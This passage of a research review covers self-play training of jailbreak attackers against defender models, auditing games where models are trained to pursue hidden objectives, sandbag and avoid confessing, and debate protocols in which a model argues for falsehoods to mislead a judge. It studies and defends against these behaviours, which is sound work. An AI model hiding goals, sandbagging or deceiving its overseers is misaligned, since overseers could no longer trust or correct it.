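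The baseline was also rather weak. The training data contained only plain requests, so the defender that trained alone apparently never practised on disguised ones. It may have done worse because of that, not because its opponent stayed the same. A fairer baseline would train it on requests rewritten by a frozen attacker.

Liu and colleagues also tested the defender against three automated attack programs that adapt to it and were not used in its training. The programs' success rates against the 14B model fell from 76% to 66%, from 21.8% to 10.8% and from 17.0% to 10.5%. The comparison is with the original model, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training against a changing attacker.

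How much usefulness the model lost depended on whether it also trained on ordinary conversations. Without them, the AlpacaEval score of the model trained with an attacker fell to 21.0%. Even with them, the model became worse at following precise instructions, though a defender trained alone declined about as much. The loss was larger for Llama 3.1 8B, whose AlpacaEval score fell from 24.7% to 21.4%.

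Wallace and colleagues did test frozen attackers, some of which could try out attacks on the defender first. Defenders that trained against a learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests. This is better evidence that the attacker's learning matters, although the experiment covered only attempts to override a developer's instructions.

They then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in tests on scenarios and classes of attack kept out of its training, and 89% on the best test. In a copy of a 2025 red-teaming competition, GPT-Red succeeded in less than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that human competitors had written.

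The result of under 4% comes from a defender that had trained on the same attacker's attacks. The human attacks are independent, but people wrote them for earlier models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. A harder test would train a new attacker against a frozen GPT-5.6, as Tseng and colleagues did to break each new defence of the Go program KataGo. Robustness figures also don't measure whether GPT-5.6 refuses more harmless requests than its predecessors. Rewarding the defender for completing its task should discourage such refusals, but checking this would require counting them separately.

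Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their defender, Qwen2.5 7B, with the original model and two earlier methods of training both sides, but not with a defender trained alone. Attack success on HarmBench fell from 18.8% to 8.1% after training with a 7B attacker and to 4.7% after training with a 14B attacker. On Do Anything Now, it fell from 39.3% to 25.7% with the 7B attacker and to 24.0% with the 14B attacker. The defender's general knowledge hardly changed, but the version trained with the 14B attacker refused about 11% of harmless requests written to look like attacks, compared with less than 1% for the original model.

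The larger attacker may have produced a safer defender, but each result comes from a single training run. When the researchers repeated their method with three random seeds, attack success on Do Anything Now had a standard deviation of 5.8 points.

Comparing the methods across papers is even less reliable. Bullwinkel and colleagues, citing an earlier paper, report that a Qwen2.5 7B model trained with Self-RedTeam answers 82.8% of XSTest's harmless questions and that 36.6% of the Do Anything Now attacks succeed against it. Liu and colleagues report 96.0% and 22.2% for the same base model and method. To rank the methods, someone would have to run all the trained defenders through the same tests.

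### Why do some attackers repeat themselves?

The three studies seem to disagree about whether training both sides keeps attacks varied. Liu and colleagues report that it does. They used a list of 35 tactics to classify about 250 attacks from each attacker. An attacker trained against a frozen defender used one tactic 86.3% of the time, while the self-play attacker used no tactic more than 29.8% of the time. The effective number of tactics was 1.9 for the first attacker and 4.6 for the second.

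Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their training tends to make attacks less varied, with the attacker using nearly the same pretext for every request. They tried two ways of keeping the attacker's word choice more random. One produced slightly more varied attacks but reduced the success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%, and the other had almost no effect.

Part of this disagreement comes from differences between the experiments. AdvGRPO's controlled study of variety trained only the attacker, against a fixed GPT-4.1. Self-RedTeam's attackers also became repetitive when the defender was fixed, so the two studies agree on this point. Bullwinkel and colleagues do say that variety tends to collapse when both sides train, and they suggest this as a reason their defender remained weak against Do Anything Now. But they didn't compare a fixed defender with a learning one.

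They also measured variety differently, by generating eight attacks for each harmful goal and checking how similar those eight were, whereas Liu and colleagues counted tactics across many different requests. An attacker that always used one tactic for fraud and another for hacking would look repetitive on the first measure and varied on the second.

GPT-Red more seriously challenges Self-RedTeam's claim. In early experiments, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker and a single defender together, but the attacker still often settled on a narrow class of attacks. They found that adding defenders with different weaknesses helped, because no single attack worked on all of them. In one test, they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and tried the attacks it had found for each one on the other eight. Many failed, so the attacker had learned to adapt its attacks to the target. Training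 against frozen defenders therefore doesn't have to make an attacker repetitive, provided there are enough different defenders.

Several differences in design could explain why a single learning defender was enough in one study but not in the other:

- **The attacker's tasks.** In Self-RedTeam, the attacker has to disguise harmless requests as well as harmful ones, which may call for different tactics. This can't be the whole explanation, because the attacker with a frozen defender had the same tasks and still became repetitive.
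- **Reasoning before the attack.** Self-RedTeam's attacker reasons privately before it writes. When the researchers removed this step, self-play produced the least varied attacks of all, so a learning defender was not enough by itself.
- **The amount of training.** Self-RedTeam trained for only 200 steps. A longer run gives an attacker more time to find one attack that nearly always works and then abandon the rest.

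AdvGRPO has two further features that may narrow the range of its attacks. It compares attempts at the same goal and reinforces whichever did best, with nothing to encourage an alternative that works equally well. It also rewards the attacker for following an assigned strategy. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest a reward for new strategies, or several sets of instructions instead of one.

None of the studies isolates these causes. Doing so would require an experiment that uses the same attacker, tasks and training method and varies only the number of defenders and whether they are frozen or learning. Researchers would also need to measure variety within each goal and across goals.

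### Contests with a planted fault

In the contests so far, nobody knows how many flaws the defender still has. If the red team finds nothing, the system may be safe or the search may have been poor. An **auditing game** solves this problem because the red team plants a fault in a model and keeps it secret. The blue team then investigates the model, and its answer is scored against the planted fault.

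Anthropic ran a game of this kind in 2025, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Marks and colleagues. The red team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the reward models that developers use in training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and it failed. This suggests that access matters a great deal, but only one team lacked it, so that team's failure could also reflect its skill or luck.

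Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made the contest large enough to give more reliable figures. They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in four models trained in different ways, for a total of 56 models. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the agent could only chat with the model, its guesses included the right answer 35.5% of the time. With the best tool, which used another model to write many varied prompts, they did so 58.0% of the time.

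These scores still apply only to a particular pair of opponents, because they depend on how the red team planted the fault. With the best tool, the agent succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing. The tool gave almost no advantage on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour and had the stronger training against confessing.

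An average can also hide differences in what each tool finds. Giving the agent summaries from an automated auditing program called Petri lowered its overall success from 35.5% to 30.9%. But the agent detected models that defer too much to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17, while its successes in detecting a hidden concern with animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. A blue team that used both approaches might therefore find more than the averages suggest.

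AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, because every model has a planted behaviour and the agent isn't penalised for its nine wrong guesses. A developer who audits a real model needs to know how often the auditor would flag a sound one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest that can measure this. A model is sandbagging when it hides what it can do. The red team supplies a mixture of sandbagging and ordinary models, and the blue team has to tell them apart, so it can lose by missing a sandbagger or by flagging an ordinary model. In a trial with five simple models, the blue team missed one of the two sandbaggers.

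Planted faults may also be easier or harder to find than faults that arise by accident. Many of Sheshadri and colleagues' models readily disclosed the planted behaviour when asked, until the researchers trained them not to. A model that picked up a fault during ordinary training might be unable to describe it, or might hide it in ways that no red team had thought to plant.

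## Why should arguing before a judge favour the truth, and how is that tested?

In an auditing game, evaluators can check the blue team's answer against the fault that the red team planted. Judged debate is for cases where the judge cannot look up the answer or work it out, because the models know more or reason better than the judge. The hope is that when two models argue against each other, a lie will be easier to expose than to defend.

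### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe the game as follows:

1. Both models see a question.
2. Each model gives an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The instruction might be to choose the model that said the most useful true thing.

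The game is zero-sum, and each model learns to maximise its chance of winning. This is self-play, with a judge instead of the game's rules deciding who wins. After training, a user can stop at step 2 and just read the answer, because the debates were meant to teach the model which answers survive criticism.

The argument that debate favours the truth depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary with the subject and the judge. If the claim holds, they expect both models to do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

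In one of their examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Alice's objection would have chosen wrongly, so the debate continues until one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line of argument and don't list every advantage of either place. That line is good evidence only if both debaters are strong, because a strong debater would have raised a better objection if there were one.

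### Checking one number instead of 64

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes to show how a short debate can settle a long calculation. Suppose Alice claims there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are 18. She has to split the range in half and give a count for each half. Bob then names the half with the false count, and Alice splits that one.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts |
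|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 11 and 8 | 11 and 7 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 3 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 57–64 | 3 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 57–60 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| 57–58 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Alice eventually has to claim that 57 is prime. The judge divides it by 3, gets 19 and rules for Bob. The judge has had to check that each pair of counts adds up, but has tested only one number instead of 64. Doubling the range adds only one split, so about a million numbers would need 20 splits.

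Alice can't avoid lying again, because her two counts must add up to her earlier false claim, so at least one of them must be false. If she had told the truth from the start, every objection by Bob would have led to a true statement, and he would have lost.

But Bob has to know which half is wrong. If he had challenged the range from 1 to 32, where Alice's count was correct, the judge would have found nothing wrong and accepted a false total.

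### The comparison with complexity classes

Complexity theory sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program and ask which problems it can settle with different kinds of help.

A judge working alone can settle problems in the class P, which a program can solve in polynomial time. If one model supplies an answer with evidence, the judge can also settle problems in NP, where a solution may be hard to find but is easy to check. With two debaters and a polynomial number of turns, the judge can settle problems in PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number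 of turns. A novice can't judge an expert's move, but can count the score after two experts have played the game to the end.

The theorem shows that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play gives the right answer. Optimal play means neither debater ever misses its best move, which could take far more computation than any real model has. The theorem also allows the judge to be designed for the problem, whereas people judge with whatever abilities they have. Irving and colleagues call the comparison an analogy and don't expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

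They also worry that people may believe whatever they already want to hear. They suggest using several judges, selecting or training better ones, and finding out which questions people judge badly. If a question is too hard for the debaters, the judge can reward a model for admitting this, but only if it can defend the admission against its opponent. Otherwise a model could win every debate by saying it doesn't know the answer.

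### Errors that neither debater can find

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described debates in which people played both the debaters and the judges. They found ways to counter several dishonest tactics. They made debaters state their claims explicitly to prevent evasion. To counter ambiguity, they proposed saving a copy of an AI debater each time it makes a statement, so that the opponent can later ask the copy what it meant. The copy has no record of the rest of the debate, so it can't choose the meaning that has since become convenient.

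They found no remedy for **obfuscated arguments**. These are long arguments for a false conclusion in which only a few steps are wrong and neither debater knows which. Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a very large number. Quick tests show that it is not prime, but its factors are extremely hard to find. A dishonest debater who says that it is prime could pick some value X and claim both that the smallest factor is not below X and that it is not above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which. If it always could, it could find the factor by repeated halving, as Bob found the number 57.

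Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. But for the physics problems they studied, they could build dishonest arguments that looked no different from honest ones. To build one, a debater chooses many steps, each of which would be true if the answer were right but has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. Some of the steps will probably be false, but the debater doesn't know which.

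Suppose an honest argument and a dishonest one each have 1,000 steps, and the dishonest one has a single error. A judge who checks one random step of the dishonest argument has a 0.1% chance of finding the error, and would need to check 950 steps for a 95% chance. The honest debater can say there is probably a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a long argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many flaws. Their examples show that the tactic is possible, but without a success rate they don't show how often trained models would discover it.

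### Writing the whole argument out

The 2018 theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) ask what an honest debater can achieve with limited computation. They represent a task as a long procedure in which some steps require a human judgement, such as whether a medical trial has a clear flaw. In the simplest version, one debater writes out every step, the other points to a step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

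The theorem assumes that people could verify the whole written argument if they had enough time, and that the debaters can accurately predict human judgements. Under these assumptions, the honest debater wins using only slightly more computation than the task itself requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. The number of human judgements stays the same regardless of the argument's length.

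People often disagree, so a second version lets a debater state what share of people would agree with a step. If the opponent objects, the judge asks a sample of people and compares their answers with the stated share. This version also assumes the Lipschitz condition, which means that a small change in the probabilities of human answers changes the probability of the final result by at most *K* times as much. The protocol then accepts a true claim at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40% of the time. Repeating the debate and taking a majority vote widens this gap.

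The number of human judgements grows with *K*² but not with the length of the argument, and it is still large. With the constants in the published protocol, a single disputed step requires about 20 million samples when *K* = 1. The researchers probably wanted a simple proof rather than a practical number, but anyone planning to use the protocol would need far fewer samples.

A more basic limit is that the theorems treat human judgements as correct by definition, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. If most people misjudge a certain kind of step, the protocol will reproduce their mistake.

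### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Writing everything out avoids obfuscation, but it gives up the main benefit of recursion, which is that nobody has to write the full argument. For example, a developer who changed a large program would have to document answers to every plausible objection. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) therefore changes the opponent's task. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

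Bob no longer needs to find the error. If Alice has hidden a mistake that neither of them can locate, Bob wins by giving her subclaims low probabilities, because she can't show that any particular probability is unreasonable.

The protocol has two guarantees:

- **An honest prover can always win** against a dishonest estimator if it can divide its claim into subclaims that the debaters can solve, and if the argument is *stable*. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on whether the main claim is true.
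- **An honest estimator wins on average** against a dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computation, even if the argument is unstable or obfuscated.

Stability excludes many sound arguments. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and fails if any one is wrong. If Bob rates each step as 99% likely to be right and treats the steps as independent, the proof has only a 37% chance of being right. The same doubts would hardly affect an argument based on 100 tests if only 60 need to succeed. The protocol will reject a true claim if every efficient argument for it depends on every step being right, as the proof does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the protocol can't distinguish such an argument from a false one.

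The second guarantee also concerns an estimator that responds to a prover whose strategy is already fixed. In self-play both would keep changing, so the theorem doesn't show that training will produce this estimator. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects the error.

### Debaters that must learn how the judge decides

These theorems are about debaters who play well and already know what the judge will accept. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn this from the judge's verdicts. In each round, a proposer gives an answer and an argument, a responder replies, and the judge states which answer the exchange supports. The debaters never see the true answer.

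The result depends on what the responder tries to minimise. Its *loss* is the number of rounds in which the judge sides with the proposer. Some of these rounds are irrefutable, because the proposer is right and has an argument that no reply can defeat. In the worst case every round is irrefutable and the responder loses them all, so every strategy has the same worst-case loss, including always agreeing with the proposer.

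Lechner and colleagues construct an example with one yes-or-no question and two possible arguments. One argument makes the judge give the true answer whatever the responder says, and the other makes the judge believe the responder. The proposer has a one-in-four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the second argument. If the responder agrees, the proposer wins, so it has no reason to change and repeats the mistake in every later round. On average, the answer is therefore wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds.

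The responder's *regret* is its loss minus the number of irrefutable rounds, which it could not have won. A responder that minimises worst-case regret can't always agree, because it would give up rounds it could have won. In the example, it always argues for the opposite answer, so the proposer keeps losing until it finds both the right answer and the argument that proves it. The proposer loses 1.5 rounds on average before then. Some of these losses come from a right answer with the wrong argument, so the average number of wrong answers is at most 1.5, however long the game lasts. More generally, the number of wrong answers never exceeds the sum of the two debaters' regrets.

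That limit is useful only if both regrets are small. In another example, debaters who minimised worst-case regret could still be wrong half the time, while two who worked together to learn the truth would make at most one mistake. The example is artificial, since the debaters know in advance the right answer to all but one of the possible questions, but it proves that opposition isn't always the best way to learn from a judge.

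Learning of this kind is also fragile, because the judge's errors can multiply instead of averaging out. For any number *d*, cooperative debaters can learn some problems with *d* mistakes if the judge is reliable, but *k* wrong verdicts on those problems can cause a number of mistakes proportional to *k* × *d*.

### Which comparison is fair?

Evaluators test whether real debates favour the truth by using questions with known answers and a judge weaker than the debaters. They compare the judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answers alone and after consultancy, in which one model argues without an opponent. In the usual version of consultancy, described in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the evaluator assigns the consultant the right answer to argue for half the time and the wrong one otherwise. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which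 answer to argue for.

The result can depend on which of these baselines is used. Suppose a model picks the right answer 90% of the time when free to choose. The judge accepts the consultant's right answers 90% of the time and wrong answers 70% of the time. After a debate, the judge is right 75% of the time.

- With assigned sides, the judge is right in 90% of the cases where the consultant is right and 30% of those where it is wrong, which averages to 60%. Debate is ahead by 15 points.
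- With open consultancy, the judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%. Debate is behind by 9 points.

The only change is how often the consultant argues for a falsehood. When an evaluator forces it to do so half the time, trusting the model looks like a mistake, even though that trust would usually be justified. Debate looks good partly because the judge always hears someone defend the right answer, while a judge listening to this consultant hears it defended only half the time.

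Assigning sides is useful because it gives the judge more errors to catch, and those are the cases that matter for oversight. Open consultancy provides few of them on many tests because current models are right so often. In the example, debate raises the judge's accuracy from 30% to 75% when the model is wrong and lowers it from 90% to 75% when the model is right. Evaluators should report accuracy separately for these two cases, because a single average depends on how often the model is wrong.

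Another baseline, double consultancy, gives the judge separate arguments for both answers. If debate does no better than this, the judge benefited from hearing both sides, not from the rebuttals. Training the consultant can also make open consultancy harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues note that Roger, who introduced the term in 2024, wanted the consultant trained on the judge's ratings, but later experiments mostly used untrained consultants.

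### When the judge can't see the text

Evaluators would like to test debaters that reason better than any human judge, but in 2018 such models didn't exist. Irving and colleagues suggested giving debaters an advantage in knowledge instead, by showing them something the judge can't see.

"AI safety via debate" tested this with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels of the digit. In the debate, two programs that saw the whole image argued for different digits and took turns revealing pixels, six in total. The honest program won 88.9% of the time. Its win rate fell to 74.4% when the dishonest program didn't have to commit to a digit at the start.

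The debaters couldn't misreport a pixel, so they could mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to show. The experiment therefore tested whether competition brings out useful evidence, but not whether a judge can recognise a false statement or a bad argument.

Later experiments with language models have a similar weakness. In a common design, the debaters read a long story, while the judge sees only a question about it and the debaters' arguments and quotations. Suppose the question is whether a ship's captain knew about a leak. If one debater quotes the sentence in which the engineer tells him, the judge can answer without noticing any flaw in the other side's reasoning, just as they could if a search tool had found the sentence.

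Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that some of the gain comes from retrieving evidence. An evaluator could measure this by giving another group of judges the same quotations without the arguments. If they do as well as the judges who saw the debate, the arguments added nothing. Retrieval still helps a judge who has too much to read, but it would not help one who has the whole proof and can't follow it.

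### Does telling the truth pay?

A more serious problem with accuracy as a measure of oversight is that it can be high even when the judge would never catch a lie. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the judge believes whatever answer the model chooses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct side of school maths problems more than 90% of the time, so a weak judge who always believed it would score very well.

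They propose measuring the **agent score difference** instead, which shows whether a model earns more by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood:

agent score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the probability that the judge gives to the right answer after the model has argued for it, and *p*(false) is the probability that the judge gives to the wrong answer after the model has argued for that. The two probabilities come from different conversations, so they needn't add up to 1. If *p*(true) is 0.8 and *p*(false) is 0.6, the difference is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. The model does better by arguing for the right answer when the difference is positive, and for the wrong answer when it is negative.

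The table applies this to the earlier example. It treats the shares as probabilities the judge states on each question, and assumes the judge alone would give the right answer a probability of 0.6.

| | Judge's accuracy | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60% | log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 |
| Consultancy, sides assigned | 60% | log(0.9 / 0.7) = 0.25 |
| Open consultancy | 84% | 0.25 |
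| OpenTrust | 90% | log(1 / 1) = 0 |
| Debate | 75% | log(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10 |

OpenTrust has the highest accuracy but gives the model no reason to be honest. Debate comes third on accuracy and first on the agent score difference. The two kinds of consultancy get the same agent score difference, because this measure doesn't depend on how often the consultant lies. That makes it more useful than accuracy for predicting what training would reward, though accuracy matters more to someone who needs correct answers from today's models. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also found that debate scored highest in a small trial with 100 maths problems and a single judge model.

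The measure relies on models that argue for a falsehood when told to. If they argue below their ability, or have not been trained to deceive a judge, *p*(false) will be too low and the protocol will look safer than it is. An average can also hide the questions that matter most. If honesty leads by 0.5 on 90 questions and lying leads by 2 on the other ten, the average is still 0.25 in favour of honesty, but training a model to win would strongly reward lying on those ten.

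## Does debate make judges more accurate?

In the first tests with human judges, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about long texts. Results improved when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Under those conditions, Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy, and human judges in a study by Khan and colleagues (2024) were up to 88% accurate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) added tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge has the same information as the debaters. On these tasks, judges did not consistently do better with debate than alone, and debate could lower their accuracy when they were much weaker than the debaters or were the same model.

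In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) cite the 88% figure as a sign of debate's potential but object that earlier studies ignored what the judges already believed.

### Judges with strong beliefs

Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people as judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges had to decide whether claims about the disease were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. The 121 claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific papers.

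In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts over three rounds, and the judge could ask them questions. In consultancy, one copy argued for an assigned verdict, which was correct about half the time. The models had reference sources to cite in both cases. Judges gave a verdict before and after each of the 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

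| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 56.0 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

After the session, debate was ahead by 10 points overall and by 15 among mainstream judges. Its lead of about 5 points among sceptical judges could be due to chance (*p* = 0.2).

Debate's lead over consultancy depends heavily on how often the consultant argued for a falsehood. In the published counts, judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant argued for the truth and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If judges responded the same way to a consultant that chose its own side (open consultancy), consultancy would match debate once the consultant chose correctly about 70% of the time. A capable model with the relevant papers could well choose correctly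 more often than that. The study therefore shows that debate protects judges from a model that is often wrong, but not that it beats open consultancy.

Debate also gave judges a more realistic idea of how reliable their verdicts were. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy. Always stating 50% would score 0.25, so judges who had heard a consultant would have scored better by doing that.

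Rahman and colleagues repeated the test with AI judges. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about as often as people. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when a prompt assigned it a human judge's background and COVID-19 beliefs, which the debaters also knew. It's unclear why taking on a person's profile should make a model more accurate. Every kind of AI judge was more accurate with debate than with consultancy, by 19 points for the small model Qwen2.5-7B.

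### Judges with weak beliefs

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as quantum computers. For each topic they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair, though no outside experts checked them. In a pair about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, the true statement was that the government banned such flights, and the false one was that it funded research and then decided the idea wasn't viable. The debater with the false statement had to argue as if nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, while its opponent could mention Concorde.

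Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and had no special documents. Each human judge took part in only one session and was told not to look anything up.

The researchers wanted about half of the judges in each condition to start with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody has built a working quantum computer. If too many judges held one view, the researchers removed some of those responses at random. This left 92 judges who read a debate and answered the question it was about, 89 who read a debate and answered a related question, and 80 who talked to a consultant. Two more conditions added a discussion after the debate. The percentages reported for these conditions imply 127 and 105 judges, for a total of 493, but Carro and colleagues report 507.

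Among the 92 judges in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen switched from a wrong answer to a right one, and four did the reverse. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than after debate.

The size of the gain depends on how the researchers selected the judges. Judges who started with the false general belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, and those who started with the true one improved from 61.7% to 70.2%, so a group with fewer mistaken judges would probably have gained less. The final accuracy is not clearly better than guessing, because a result from 92 judges has a standard error of about 5 points.

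The evidence that debate works better than consultancy is also weaker than these figures suggest. The main tests compare each group with its own earlier answers, not with the other group. The two groups' final accuracies differ by about 9 points, with a standard error of nearly 8. Their changes in accuracy differ by about 19 points, with a standard error of about 9, which is better evidence for debate. However, the consultancy group had 48 judges with the true general belief and only 32 with the false one, so it started higher and had less room to improve.

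Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions. The 89 judges who answered a different question about the same topic scored 58.4%, almost the same as the main group, but their score was not significantly better than chance.

#### The same debates with AI judges

Carro and colleagues gave the debates to eight AI models as well. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

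| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4 | 62.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2 | 58.6 |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The larger models already answered most questions correctly without a debate, which left little room for debate to improve their accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4, the only model tested with both debate and consultancy, also lost accuracy after consultancy.

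The small models lost accuracy mostly because they preferred whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, but only 42.4% when it came second. An evaluator who showed every debate in one order could have reported either a gain or a large loss for the same judge, depending on whether the true side came first.

To imitate mistaken human judges, the researchers also told models to hold a true or a false belief about the topic. With these instructions, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, while the accuracy of the other three large models hardly changed. But the prompt also told the judges to revise their belief if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have found the debate unconvincing, or may have given more weight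 to the instruction to hold the belief than to the instruction to revise it.

### Do juries do better than single judges?

A jury could help if its members make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

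The weighted vote had the highest final score of any method with human judges, but it was right for only two more groups than the plain vote. The researchers also formed these groups afterwards from existing answers, so the members never met. Ordinary voting could explain the result. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, roughly individuals' accuracy after the debates, their majority is right about 65% of the time.

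Discussing the debate did not measurably improve people's accuracy. Those who talked in a chat room in groups of two to four were 63.0% accurate after the debate and 62.2% accurate after the discussion, but their confidence kept rising. Those who discussed the debate with two AI models went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could be due to chance.

Stated confidence may be more useful for deciding which verdicts to trust. In the pooled data on human judges, 61.3% of all verdicts after a debate were right, compared with 74.0% of those with a confidence of at least 75. An overseer could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest to an expert, though a strict cutoff leaves few to act on, because only 27.6% of verdicts had a confidence of 85 or more.

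Discussion among AI judges is in effect a peer debate, and it had the same weakness. The researchers gave each jury's members conflicting beliefs. In juries of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. Requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, and juries of seven did no better than juries of three.

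Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member juries that mixed different models from 58.3% to 64.3%. The jurors also had different invented backgrounds, so the experiment doesn't show whether the mix of models or the backgrounds caused the improvement.

### When the judge can see the whole problem

Elasky and colleagues hid nothing from the judge, so debate could help only by making the judge better at checking the proposed solution. The table shows how much debate added to the judge's macro-F1 score compared with open consultancy. It also shows how often, according to a review of transcripts, the judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict.

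| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

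Debate helped in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points, and Elasky and colleagues consider this estimate more reliable. Where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected about as many correct ones as before. If developers use the verdicts as training rewards, this improvement is more useful than rejecting fewer correct solutions, because approving a wrong solution teaches a model to repeat it.

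Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if two conditions hold:

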